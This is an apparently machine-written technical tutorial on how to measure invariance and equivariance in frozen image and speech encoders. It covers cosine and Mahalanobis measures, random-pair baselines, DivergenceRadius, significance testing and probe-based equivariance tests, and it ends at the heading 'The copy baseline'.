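# Invariance and equivariance of pretrained representations: how to test for them and how training augmentations shape them

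## What invariance and equivariance mean for a pretrained encoder

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a few seconds of speech, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. In most encoders, the embedding has between a few hundred and a few thousand numbers. Invariance and equivariance describe how the embedding responds to changes in the input. An encoder is invariant to a change if the embedding stays the same. It is equivariant if the embedding changes in a way that can be computed from the original embedding and the size of the change to the input. For example, a speech encoder is invariant to reverberation if it gives a sentence the same embedding whether it is spoken in a small room or a large hall. It is equivariant to pitch if the embedding shifts by the same amount in the same direction each time the voice rises a semitone.

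Most people who use an encoder download one that somebody else has pretrained on a large collection of images or recordings. They keep its weights fixed, or "frozen", and train a small model called a probe to predict some property of the input from the embedding. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used one frozen image encoder for object detection, segmentation and much else, and matched or beat specialised systems. A linear probe has a single layer, so it can only take weighted sums of the embedding's entries. If a frozen encoder has discarded a piece of information, no probe of any size can recover it.

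A transformation here is a defined change to the input, with a parameter that sets the size of the change. JPEG compression has a quality setting, and lower settings lose more detail. Reverberation time, or RT60, is the number of seconds a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels after its source stops. It is about half a second in a furnished living room and several seconds in a cathedral. A hue shift turns every colour in an image by the same fraction of the colour wheel. A pitch shift moves a recording up or down by some number of semitones, with twelve to the octave. In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) applied all four to image and speech encoders. They varied JPEG quality from 0 to 100 and reverberation time from 0 to 3 seconds, and shifted hue by up to half a turn and pitch by up to an octave in either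 direction. They tested invariance with compression and reverberation, and equivariance with hue and pitch. This is a sensible split, but a forensic analyst looking for doctored JPEGs would want an encoder that is equivariant to compression and invariant to hue.

### The definitions

Write E for the encoder, x for an input and T for a transformation at some setting of its parameter. The encoder is invariant to T if, for every input,

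E(T(x)) = E(x).

It is equivariant to T if there is a map T' acting on embeddings such that, for every input,

E(T(x)) = T'(E(x)).

Equivariance means that altering the input and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it first and then applying T' to the embedding. T' can depend on the parameter (a large hue shift can have a different T' from a small one), but it has to be the same map for all inputs. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) gave an early version of these definitions for image encoders and treated invariance as a special case of equivariance. If T' is the identity, which leaves every embedding unchanged, the second equation becomes the first, so every invariant encoder is also trivially equivariant. When people call an encoder equivariant, they nearly always mean that T' is not the identity.

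T' can be very different from T. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of an encoder in which rotating the input shifts the feature map sideways by a distance that depends on the angle. Lenc and Vedaldi give a real case, HOG, a hand-designed descriptor that records the directions of edges in each cell of a grid over the image. Mirroring the image only reorders the numbers in the HOG vector, because cells on the left swap with cells on the right and each edge direction swaps with its mirror image. T' is therefore a fixed reordering of the entries, and the equation holds exactly.

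Some authors define equivariance using mathematical groups, which requires every transformation to have an inverse. A quarter turn has an inverse, but Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* that random cropping does not, because nothing can restore the part of the picture outside the crop. JPEG compression has no inverse for a similar reason. The equations above don't require inverses, so one can still ask whether an encoder satisfies them for compression or cropping.

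Invariance also has a second definition, which matters when a training method and a test seem to disagree. In *EquiMod*, Devillers and Lefort (2022) distinguish E(T(x)) = E(x), where an altered input has the same embedding as the original, from E(T₁(x)) = E(T₂(x)), where any two altered copies share an embedding. If an encoder maps every compressed copy of a photograph, from quality 10 to quality 50, to one point and the uncompressed original to another, it satisfies the second equation but not the first. The two definitions are equivalent when the permitted alterations include leaving the input unchanged, which Devillers and Lefort take to be true of recent training methods.

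An encoder can fail to be invariant without being equivariant. Devillers and Lefort note that if an encoder gives different inputs different embeddings, transforming an input will change its embedding somehow. Equivariance also requires that change to follow a rule.

### Three encoders for coloured shapes

In a toy example, the 24 possible inputs are a circle and a square in each of twelve hues. The hues are arranged like the hours on a clock, with red at 0, green at 4 and blue at 8. The transformation shifts the hue by d hours, so a shift of 4 turns a red circle green and a blue square red, since hour 12 is the same as hour 0.

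The shape-only encoder outputs one number, 0 for a circle and 1 for a square. The separate encoder outputs two numbers, the shape and then the hue, so a red circle becomes (0, 0) and a green circle (0, 4). The scrambled encoder uses the same 24 pairs but assigns them to the inputs by a fixed random shuffle. A red circle might become (1, 7), a green circle (0, 2), a red square (0, 9) and a green square (1, 3).

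| Encoder | Invariant to hue shift | Equivariant to hue shift | What a probe can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-only | Yes | Only trivially: T' is the identity | Shape |
| Separate | No, though its first number is | Yes: T' adds d to the second number, clock-fashion | Shape and hue, with a linear probe |
| Scrambled | No | Only through a lookup table | Shape and hue, but only by memorising the inputs |

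In the scrambled encoder, a hue shift of 4 moves the red circle's embedding from (1, 7) to (0, 2), which is one down and five down. The same shift moves the red square's from (0, 9) to (1, 3), which is one up and six down, so no single step describes both. A T' still exists, because one can look up which input an embedding belongs to, shift that input's hue, and look up the new embedding. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that an invertible encoder always has such a map, since one can decode, transform and encode again. Read literally, then, the definition makes every encoder that loses no information equivariant to every transformation, which leaves it nearly empty. To be useful, it must also require T' to be simple, and whoever designs the test has to choose how simple. Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, require a linear map, and the scrambled encoder fails by that standard even though it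 has lost no information.

A linear probe for hue succeeds on the separate encoder but does badly on the other two. The shape-only encoder contains no information about hue, while the scrambled encoder contains all of it in a form the probe cannot use. Lin and colleagues criticise earlier tests for not distinguishing these two failures. To check that their own scores do distinguish them, they directly altered the activations of one network layer on handwritten digits. Without any alteration, the invariance and equivariance scores were both near 1. When they shifted, scaled or rotated the activations, invariance dropped sharply but equivariance stayed above 0.85. Random activations scored close to zero on both.

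Informativeness, a third quality, is how well a probe can read some property of the input from the embedding. It is easily confused with the other two, partly because the same probes often measure it. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every input is invariant to every transformation, but a probe can read nothing about the input from that vector. An encoder can also be exactly invariant to hue shifts while a probe still predicts hue better than chance. If most squares in a dataset of coloured shapes are blue, a probe on an encoder that represents only shape will learn to predict blue for squares and will usually be right. Many things in photographs also have typical colours, such as grass, sky and bananas, so a decent hue score does not prove that the encoder responds to colour. Shifting an image's hue and measuring how the embedding changes is a much more direct test.

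Good results on a task do not show whether an encoder is invariant either. A program that sorts circles from squares gives the same answers whether it uses the shape-only encoder or the separate one. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the same thing in trained image classifiers. The experiment added extra coordinates to a classifier's internal representation while leaving every prediction unchanged. On the image dataset STL-10, the representation's measured sensitivity rose by about 0.23 for colour jitter (small random changes of colour) and by about as much for cropping and resizing.

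Trained networks satisfy either equation only approximately, so both properties come in degrees, and one can increase without the other decreasing. Lin and colleagues trained an image classifier with and without small random rotations, shifts and rescalings of its training images. These augmentations raised the deepest layer's invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance in the deeper layers from about 0.45 to 0.62. This joint increase is consistent with invariance being a special case of equivariance.

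### Neither property is good in itself

Whether an encoder should be invariant to hue depends on the task. A wildlife camera that detects birds should give the same answer at dawn and at noon, for a crow and for a canary, so invariance to hue suits it well. A machine that sorts tins of paint by colour would be useless with the same encoder. The camera would also need colour information to identify the species of bird.

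Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give examples of invariances that help with some tasks and hurt with others. Invariance to colour seems to help in telling broad groups of animals apart, but it hurts with many birds and flowers, and it prevents an encoder from telling red cars from yellow ones. Invariance to rotation suits aerial photographs, which have no natural way up, but hurts when software must display a photograph the right way up. The effect can vary even within a single dataset. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports that random colour changes in training may help with most categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, but harm flowers, while random rotation does the reverse.

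*Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that anyone who wanted invariance to colour could get it exactly by converting every image to greyscale before encoding it. Hardly anyone does this, because too many tasks need colour, yet hue shifts and random greyscaling remain routine in training. I take this as good evidence that people randomise colour for some reason besides wanting an encoder that ignores it.

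### The kinds of pretraining

How an encoder treats colour, compression or reverberation depends largely on its training. In supervised training, the oldest method, the network learns to predict human-supplied labels, and users then take the output of the layer before the final prediction as the embedding. ResNets and vision transformers (ViTs), two common network designs, are often trained this way on ImageNet. Whisper, a supervised audio model, learned from 680,000 hours of speech.

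The other recipes mostly don't use labels. Many of them start by altering each training image at random. Each alteration is called an augmentation, and each altered copy is called a view. For instance, *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) takes a random crop of the image, jitters its colours, and sometimes mirrors it or turns it grey. Two views of the same image form a positive pair.

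Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of a positive pair together and pushes those of different images apart, which encourages the network to ignore whatever the augmentations vary. MoCo, by He and colleagues, pushes each image's embedding away from those in a queue of recently encoded images. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which uses the other images in the same training batch instead. SimCLR applies its loss to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which users discard after training. They keep the embedding from the stage before it, so the loss encourages invariance in that embedding only indirectly.

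The DINO family is trained by self-distillation. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) train a "student" network to match the output of a "teacher" network when the two are given different views of the same image. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. The objective has no contrastive loss or any other term that pushes different images apart, although Plachouras and colleagues classify DINO as contrastive learning plus distillation. Like contrastive methods, DINO uses augmented views, including colour jitter. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are larger successors.

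Masked prediction hides part of the input and trains the network to fill it in. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides as much as 75% of an image and reconstructs the missing pixels. *HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) applies masked prediction to speech. It sorts short slices of sound into clusters, then trains the network to predict the cluster of each hidden slice. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) combines masked prediction with contrastive learning by training a speech model to pick the true content of a hidden slice from a set of decoys.

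The last group learns from captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) presents CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million images with accompanying text, so that each image's embedding is close to that of its own text. CLAP does the same for sound, and the version in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (2022) uses 2.5 million captioned recordings. In both methods, the caption replaces the second view, so training encourages the embedding to keep information that captions mention. For example, captions like "a red car" encourage an image encoder to keep colour, while few captions mention JPEG quality.

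## Testing invariance: comparing embeddings before and after a transformation

The simplest way to test invariance is to transform some inputs and compare each one's embedding before and after. This requires no labels or probe. The drop in a classifier's accuracy on transformed inputs is another measure, but it depends on the classifier and its task as well as the encoder. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson et al., 2022) introduces metrics that measure invariance separately from accuracy and loss.

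### The procedure

1. Choose a transformation and a realistic range for its parameter.
2. Draw a sample of inputs, and one or more parameter values for each.
3. Embed every original and every altered copy with the frozen encoder.
4. Compare the two embeddings in each pair, usually by cosine similarity.
5. Plot the result against the parameter, and report the overall average beside the plot.

Plachouras and colleagues tested invariance to reverberation and JPEG compression. For the reverberation test, they simulated a room around audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. For the JPEG test, they compressed photographs from ImageNet's validation set. They drew each transformation's parameter uniformly from its range and measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered inputs.

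The result depends heavily on the range of transformation strengths tested. If reverberation times are drawn uniformly between 0 and 3 seconds, only a sixth fall below the half-second typical of a living room, so the average describes halls and churches more than homes. A narrower range would be better for choosing a voice assistant's encoder. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used only JPEG qualities from 30 to 70, to match realistic editing.

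An average can also hide where an encoder fails. Suppose one encoder has a similarity of 0.95 at every JPEG quality above 20 and 0.40 at 20 and below, while another has 0.84 throughout. Both average 0.84 over the full range, but a plot of similarity against quality shows the difference. The first is better for a photo-sharing site that never compresses below quality 50, and the second is better for heavily compressed thumbnails.

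A setting that changes nothing is a useful check, because the similarity there should be exactly 1. If it isn't, something else is altering the inputs, such as random cropping left on by mistake. Simulated reverberation can also change a recording's loudness and length. To separate these effects from the reverberation itself, one can pass the original through the same software at its most neutral setting and use that copy as the reference.

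Some changes, such as a new viewpoint, are hard to simulate. Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, used collections like COIL-100, which has 72 photographs of each of 100 objects, taken at different angles. No photograph is the original, so they averaged over all pairs that show the same object. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, used video and treated the frames just before and after a given frame as altered copies of it. Real footage is harder to control. They rotated a camera by hand, which added other small movements, and their results from real and synthetic changes agreed less closely for rotation than for sideways movement.

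### Cosine similarity and distance

The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u·v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Length has no effect, so an alteration that doubled every entry of the embedding would still score 1. This matters if a later probe uses the raw vectors. Wei and Wu (2026), in *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models*, used a measure that does register changes of length. They divided the distance between the two embeddings by the length of the first and took the median over inputs.

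In ordinary distance, the entries that vary most count for most. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction in units of the embeddings' usual spread in that direction:

√((u − v) Σ⁻¹ (u − v)ᵀ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. A value of 0 means perfect invariance. There is no fixed maximum, but two unrelated inputs are typically about √(2d) apart when the embedding has d entries, which is 64 for an encoder with 2,048. Estimating Σ takes more inputs than the embedding has entries, preferably many more, because otherwise Σ has no inverse. The measure also magnifies directions in which the embeddings barely vary, and these may contain little but noise.

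Ericsson and Gouk reported Mahalanobis distance and a version of cosine similarity. Before taking the cosine, they subtracted the average embedding from every vector and rescaled the directions to equal spread, a step called whitening. The similarity between unrelated inputs then averages close to 0, which makes the scores much easier to compare between encoders.

### Counting how often a unit keeps firing

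Goodfellow and colleagues treated each unit, meaning a single entry of a network's output, as a feature detector. A unit "fires" when its value passes a threshold, set so that this happens for 1% of random inputs. Some units signal their feature with low values, so the test can reverse the sign. They then found the inputs that activate the unit most strongly, transformed them slightly, and measured how often it still fired. The invariance score is this local firing rate divided by the global rate of 1%. A unit that fires for 30% of the transformed inputs scores 30, and the maximum is 100.

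Dividing by the global rate stops a unit from scoring well just because it is always on. If a unit fires for every input, both rates are 100% and it scores only 1. In the experiments, networks whose units had all learned nearly the same function also tended to score very low.

Goodfellow and colleagues scored a whole network by averaging over only its best-scoring units, since different units may be invariant to different things. An encoder can therefore score well even if most of its embedding changes. The score also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating all the embeddings together changes every unit's values, but preserves all distances and angles and doesn't affect what information a linear probe can extract.

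Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, adapted the measure for object recognition. If 10% of the images show dogs, an ideal dog detector should fire for all of those images, but a 1% threshold lets it fire for only a tenth of them. They therefore set a separate threshold for each class, so that a unit fires as often as the class occurs. They also picked the best 10 or 25 units for each class, averaged over classes, and reported the result as a percentage of the maximum. This version needs labels and, by design, combines invariance with the ability to tell classes apart. The resulting score is useful for choosing an object classifier but not very informative about other tasks.

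### DivergenceRadius

Liu and colleagues started from five properties that they wanted in a measure:

- It lies between 0 and 1, with 0 the most robust.
- Widening the parameter range never lowers it.
- It is 0 if every altered copy has the same embedding as the original.
- It is 1 if the embeddings of some set of altered copies cancel out, as they do when they spread evenly in all directions.
- Rotating all the embeddings together leaves it unchanged.

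An average cosine similarity fails the second requirement, because adding mild settings to the range makes the encoder look more robust. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using extremes. Their cosine measure is (1 − c)/2, where c is the lowest cosine similarity between any two versions of an image, including the original. Their Euclidean measure is half the largest distance between any two versions. They scaled every embedding to length 1, and for such vectors

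‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v).

Dividing both sides by 4 shows that the Euclidean measure is the square root of the cosine measure, so the two always rank encoders the same way on a given image.

Both measures fail the fourth requirement. Suppose an image has three versions whose embeddings are evenly spaced around a circle, 120 degrees apart. The embeddings sum to zero, so the value should be 1. But the cosine between any two is −0.5, which gives 0.75 for the cosine measure and 0.87 for the Euclidean one.

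DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions of the image, and it satisfies all five requirements. In the circle example, that ball has radius 1. With only two versions, the ball's diameter is the distance between them, so DivergenceRadius equals the Euclidean measure. If the radius is r, any two versions have a cosine of at least 1 − 2r², which is 0.98 for a radius of 0.1.

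The new measure seems to add little in practice. Liu and colleagues tested nine transformations, including blur, noise and simulated fog, and reached the same conclusions with cosine similarity. They never encountered the worst case that distinguishes the two measures.

Their result on sampling is more useful. For one CLIP encoder and JPEG compression, the estimated radius nearly stopped growing at five quality settings when they were equally spaced, and at about twenty when they were random. Equally spaced settings include both ends of the range, where the embeddings probably differ most. Five settings may be too few to plot a curve with a sharp bend. For hue, one of the five is redundant if the range runs from half a turn one way to half a turn the other, because both ends give the same colours.

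### Crowded embeddings and the random-pair baseline

If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated inputs would have a cosine near 0, give or take about 1/√d, where d is the embedding dimension. But trained encoders often crowd their embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated inputs look similar. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, measured this effect in six text encoders. The encoders ranked pairs of sentences almost equally well, but 17.5% of the pairs reached a cosine of 0.8 with one encoder and 84.5% with another. For pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human similarity rating (from 0 to 1) was 0.76 with one encoder and 0.19 with another.

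Raw cosine is therefore a reasonable way to compare two transformations on one encoder, but a poor way to compare two encoders. A simple remedy is to measure the average cosine between embeddings of unrelated inputs, called the random-pair baseline. If s is the average similarity between originals and altered copies, and b is the baseline, the corrected score is

(s − b) / (1 − b).

The normalized score (s − b)/(1 − b) compares s, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an input and its altered copy, with b, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of unrelated inputs. It is 1 for perfect invariance and 0 when an altered copy is no closer to its original than an unrelated input would be. Suppose encoder A has s = 0.90 and b = 0.80, while encoder B has s = 0.70 and b = 0.10. A scores 0.10/0.20 = 0.50 and B scores 0.60/0.90 = 0.67, so B is more invariant by this measure even though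 A has a much higher raw cosine similarity.

The corrected score can also be written in terms of distance. For vectors of length 1, squared distance is 2 − 2cos, so the score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared distance between the embeddings of an original and its altered copy to the average squared distance between the embeddings of unrelated inputs. This ratio is one half for encoder A and one third for encoder B.

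The baseline takes almost no extra computation, because it only pairs the existing embeddings differently. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines the similarity of a negative pair (two different inputs) after altering both inputs. Computing b this way as well is useful for severe alterations, because a much higher value than for unaltered inputs means the alteration is pushing all the embeddings towards the same place. Plachouras and colleagues reported raw cosine similarity without a baseline, so their rankings of encoders may partly reflect how crowded each encoder's embeddings are.

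The other measures need the same reference point. In encoder A, two unrelated images with a cosine similarity of 0.80 have a DivergenceRadius of 0.32, a value that looks fairly robust on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Perfect invariance | Altered copy no closer than an unrelated input | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine similarity | 1 | b, which varies by encoder | Misleads between encoders |
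| Cosine after whitening | 1 | About 0 | Needs a large sample of embeddings |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | About √(2d) | Magnifies directions with little variation |
| Unit-firing score, 1% threshold | 100 | About 1 | Ignores most units and depends on the axes |
| DivergenceRadius, two versions | 0 | About √((1 − b)/2) | Depends only on the most extreme settings |

Ranking avoids the problem of scale, because stretching or squeezing the cosine scale doesn't change which embedding is nearest. *CDAE* (2026), which tests text encoders on corrupted sentences, reports cosine similarity together with top-1 retrieval, the share of corrupted sentences whose nearest clean sentence is their own original. However, the retrieval score depends on the number of sentences in the pool, and it can reach 100% even when the embeddings have moved a good deal.

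### What an untrained encoder scores

Even a corrected score doesn't show that training produced the invariance. Ericsson and Gouk ran their tests on a ResNet-50 with random weights. When they turned photographs grey, the untrained network had an average similarity of 0.81, the same as a network trained on ImageNet's labels. These scores already include centring and whitening, so crowding cannot explain them. The likely reason is that a grey photograph keeps most of the original's pattern of light and dark, and a random network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Training did make a difference when they mirrored the photographs, raising the average similarity from 0.56 to 0.92.

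An untrained network of the same design is therefore a second baseline. Its result depends on the random initialization, so it is better to average over several sets of weights, and Wei and Wu used ten.

Invariance can arise before the input reaches the network. Many encoders first normalise each input, for example by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. Doubling a recording's volume then has no effect, because normalisation maps the loud and quiet versions to the same numbers. More generally, this normalisation removes any change from x to ax + c, where a is positive and both a and c are the same across the whole input. The encoder is therefore exactly invariant to such changes, whatever the network's weights.

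Wei and Wu studied an encoder for Raman spectra, which chemists use to identify substances from the light they scatter. They trained probes on spectra processed by one laboratory's method and tested them on spectra processed another way. The probe on the encoder's embeddings seemed to keep much more of its accuracy than the probe on raw spectra, with an 18-point advantage. The advantage disappeared after they excluded the processing changes that normalisation alone removes. Across six datasets, a probe on the normalised spectra alone scored 52.0%, compared with 50.5% for a probe on the encoder's embeddings.

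One can check for this by normalising an original and its altered copy and looking at the largest difference between them. Wei and Wu counted a transformation as removed if that difference was below 0.001 for at least 99% of inputs. The check doesn't involve the network, so it can also show before training whether an augmentation will have any effect. When Wei and Wu trained a small network with random rescaling before normalisation, it learned no invariance to rescaling. When they rescaled after normalisation instead, the relative distance between embeddings fell from 0.334 to 0.041. Image encoders usually subtract the same constants from every photograph, which doesn't cancel a change in brightness.

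### Collapsed encoders and small changes that a probe can read

A collapsed encoder, which gives every input the same vector, has a cosine similarity of 1. Its random-pair baseline is also 1, so the corrected score becomes 0/0, which at least makes the problem visible. Partial collapse is more common and easier to miss. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025), one way of training for invariance to rotation shrank nearly all the distances between images. The new distances had almost no relation to the old ones, with an R² of 0.06. (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, with 1 being perfect.)

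Mo, Sun and Li (2023), in *Exploring Data Augmentations on Self-/Semi-/Fully- Supervised Pre-trained Models*, reported a "diversity" score alongside their invariance score, but it does not detect collapse. The diversity score compares altered copies of the same image with each other, and by their formula it rises as those copies become more alike. A collapsed encoder would therefore get the highest possible value on both scores. Detecting collapse requires comparing the embeddings of different images.

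A high similarity also doesn't mean that the encoder has discarded the information. If one entry of an embedding of length 1 changes from 0 to 0.1, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.995, yet a linear probe can read that entry perfectly if nothing else affects it. Something similar seems to happen in real encoders. One network that Ericsson and Gouk trained with colour augmentations had a similarity of 0.99 under changes of hue, but a probe on its embeddings could still predict the background colour of computer-generated scenes with an R² of 0.88. The two results come from different sets of images and the probe was nonlinear, but they are a strong reason not to treat 0.99 as proof that colour is gone.

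It is less clear whether smaller changes in the embedding mean better performance. Liu and colleagues compared different kinds of edits on one encoder and found that edits with a larger average DivergenceRadius caused larger drops in accuracy, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.94 across two datasets and two classifiers. Wei and Wu found a counterexample when they compared an encoder with its own normalisation. They processed spectra with two versions of the same mathematical operation, one crude and one smoothed. The encoder cut the relative distance between the two versions from 0.163 to 0.054, but a probe trained on the smoothed version and tested on the crude one scored 56.1% with the encoder and 77.8% with normalisation alone. Invariance scores therefore seem good at predicting which alterations will hurt a given encoder, but they are much weaker evidence about which encoder to choose.

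### Layer, pooling and preprocessing

The invariance score can differ between layers, so *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* measures invariance separately for each layer and for single activations. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) finds that deep networks learn some invariances gradually across layers. With a frozen encoder, the layer to test is the one that will feed the probe. For SimCLR, this is normally the output before the projection head.

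Pooling, the step that combines many vectors into one, can also affect the result. A vision transformer produces a vector for each patch of the image and usually also a summary vector called the CLS token. Speech encoders produce a vector for every short slice of sound. Averaging these slice vectors discards their order, so it can make an encoder look invariant to small shifts in time even if every vector has changed.

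*Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) is a good example of what to report. It gives the exact checkpoint, layer, pooling and image resizing method for each encoder. Several encoders, including DINOv2, shrink a square image to 256 pixels a side and keep only the central 224, which removes nearly a quarter of its area. Others, including the masked autoencoder, keep the whole image. An alteration near the edge would therefore reach only the encoders that don't crop.

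Resizing also affects tests of JPEG compression, because shrinking a large photograph after compressing it averages away much of the damage. If the photograph is compressed after shrinking, the damage is not reduced. Compressing first is more realistic for photographs from the web. Either order is defensible, but scores from the two are not comparable.

### Testing a difference for significance

Suppose two encoders have average similarities of 0.25 and 0.19 on the same 1,000 images. Ericsson and Gouk tested such differences with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its true value by chance. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the average exceeds its true value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this probability to δ gives the threshold

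t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the threshold t is 0.039. Ericsson and Gouk compared three encoders, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of comparisons. This raises t to 0.045, and the difference of 0.06 is still significant.

This calculation sets the threshold too low because it assumes that the difference between two similarities lies between 0 and 1. If both similarities are between 0 and 1, their difference can be anywhere from −1 to 1, which doubles the threshold to 0.09. The difference of 0.06 that Ericsson and Gouk marked as significant for random cropping falls below this threshold. Cosines can also be negative, and allowing for that doubles the threshold again.

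Hoeffding's inequality does not account for how much the values actually vary, so its intervals are much wider than necessary when the values vary little. If the difference between the encoders has a standard deviation of 0.1 across images, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average difference extends only about 0.006 either side. A paired bootstrap also uses the actual variation, by repeatedly resampling the images with replacement and recalculating the average difference. Wei and Wu did this 10,000 times for each interval. But when they resampled only six datasets, several differences that were significant under the bootstrap were not significant under a t-test, so the bootstrap is risky with very few units.

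In all of these tests, n should be the number of independent inputs. Ericsson and Gouk made 256 altered copies of each photograph for many of their transformations, but copies of the same photograph are not independent. The safe approach is to average over the copies of each photograph first and then test the 1,000 averages, one per photograph.

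## Testing equivariance: recovering the parameter and predicting the transformed embedding

A test of equivariance has to restrict which functions can be used to map an input's embedding to the embedding of the transformed input. If any function were allowed, a lookup table would make every encoder that loses no information count as equivariant. Which encoders pass depends largely on this restriction.

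The strictest limit on the map from E(x) to E(T(x)) is the identity, which makes the test one for invariance. A rotation is less strict, since it can move every embedding but must preserve the distances and angles between them. *Structuring Representation Geometry with Rotationally Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (2023) fits one rotation R to all inputs at once, so that R·E(x) is as close as possible to E(T(x)). This is Wahba's problem, which has an exact solution that needs no training. Less strict still are a linear map, which can also stretch and compress the space, and a small neural network, which can bend it.

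The coloured shapes show how much the limit matters. The separate encoder records hue as a number from 0 to 11, so a shift of 4 turns hue 3 into 7 but hue 10 into 2. No linear map can fit all twelve hues, even with a constant added, but a small network can. Another encoder might place the hues evenly around a circle. Its embedding contains the same information, but a shift of 4 is now a rotation of 120 degrees, so it passes even the rotation test.

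### The parameter-prediction test

Plachouras and colleagues propose two tests that use small probes. In one, which they call P-equivariance, the probe predicts a transformation's parameter from the embeddings before and after the transformation.

1. Draw a parameter value p for each input x, and apply the transformation.
2. Embed both versions with the frozen encoder, which gives z = E(x) and z′ = E(T(x)).
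3. Join z and z′ end to end, and train a probe g to predict p from the result.
4. Measure the error on inputs that the probe has not seen.

For a continuous parameter, the usual loss is

(g(z ⊕ z′) − p)²,

where ⊕ means joining two vectors end to end. Plachouras and colleagues used two kinds of probe, one with a single layer and one with hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. Training stopped when the loss on separate validation data stopped improving. The image probes learned from 10% of ImageNet's training set, and the speech probes from 100 hours of LibriSpeech. Besides hue and pitch, the transformations were changes of saturation, brightness and playback speed, and added white noise. The reported score is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better.

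Hue needs extra care because it is circular. Shifting it by half a turn in either direction gives the same image, so no encoder can distinguish +0.5 from −0.5. Squared error nevertheless treats them as the two most distant answers, so slight uncertainty in the probe's prediction near the ends of the range leads to a large error. Predicting the sine and cosine of the shift instead would avoid this.

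Passing this test shows that the embeddings contain enough information to identify the transformation, but not that the embedding changes according to a rule. Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023) argue in *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations* that training methods that predict parameters are not truly equivariant, because they guarantee neither that a map from z to z′ exists nor that it is simple. The paper still uses rotation prediction as one of its main scores, alongside a separate test of the map.

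### The embedding-prediction test

The embedding-prediction test, or R-equivariance, looks for the map directly. The probe receives the original embedding and the parameter, and predicts the transformed embedding. With squared error, the loss is

‖g(z, p′) − z′‖²,

where p′ is the parameter after a linear layer has expanded it into 32 numbers. Plachouras and colleagues scaled all embeddings to length 1, used two hidden layers of 512 units, and scored the predictions by mean squared error and cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the easier of the two to compare between encoders. If the squared error is an average over entries, as it is in most software, it shrinks as the embedding gets longer, because the entries of a unit vector are smaller when there are more of them.

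The probe's width can also affect the result. Its output is a linear function of 512 hidden units, so its predictions span at most 512 dimensions. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 entries, so the probe may be unable even to reproduce its input. Plachouras and colleagues found that larger networks generally scored worse on this test, and suggested that larger networks have more complex embedding spaces. The probe's width may also contribute, since the two smaller ResNets output 512 numbers and the two larger ones output 2,048. Training the probe to predict the difference z′ − z, and then adding z back, removes this problem.

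### Why an encoder can pass one test and fail the other

Suppose an encoder records hue in one entry of a 100-entry embedding, and the other 99 entries change erratically whenever the hue changes. A parameter probe does very well because it can subtract the original image's hue entry from the transformed image's and ignore the rest. An embedding probe has to predict all 100 entries, and on new inputs it fails on 99 of them.

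The transformation may also reveal something new, such as the print on the back of a mug first photographed from the front. If the encoder represents such details, the embedding of the turned mug can't be fully predicted from the first embedding, even if the angle is easy to recover from the two embeddings.

The reverse happens when the embedding barely changes. A hue shift does nothing to a grey photograph, so the new embedding is trivial to predict but the shift is impossible to recover. Every grey image in the test set therefore raises the parameter error for any encoder. If the encoder is invariant to hue, the embedding is just as easy to predict and the shift just as impossible to recover for colour photographs, because their embeddings don't change either.

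### The copy baseline

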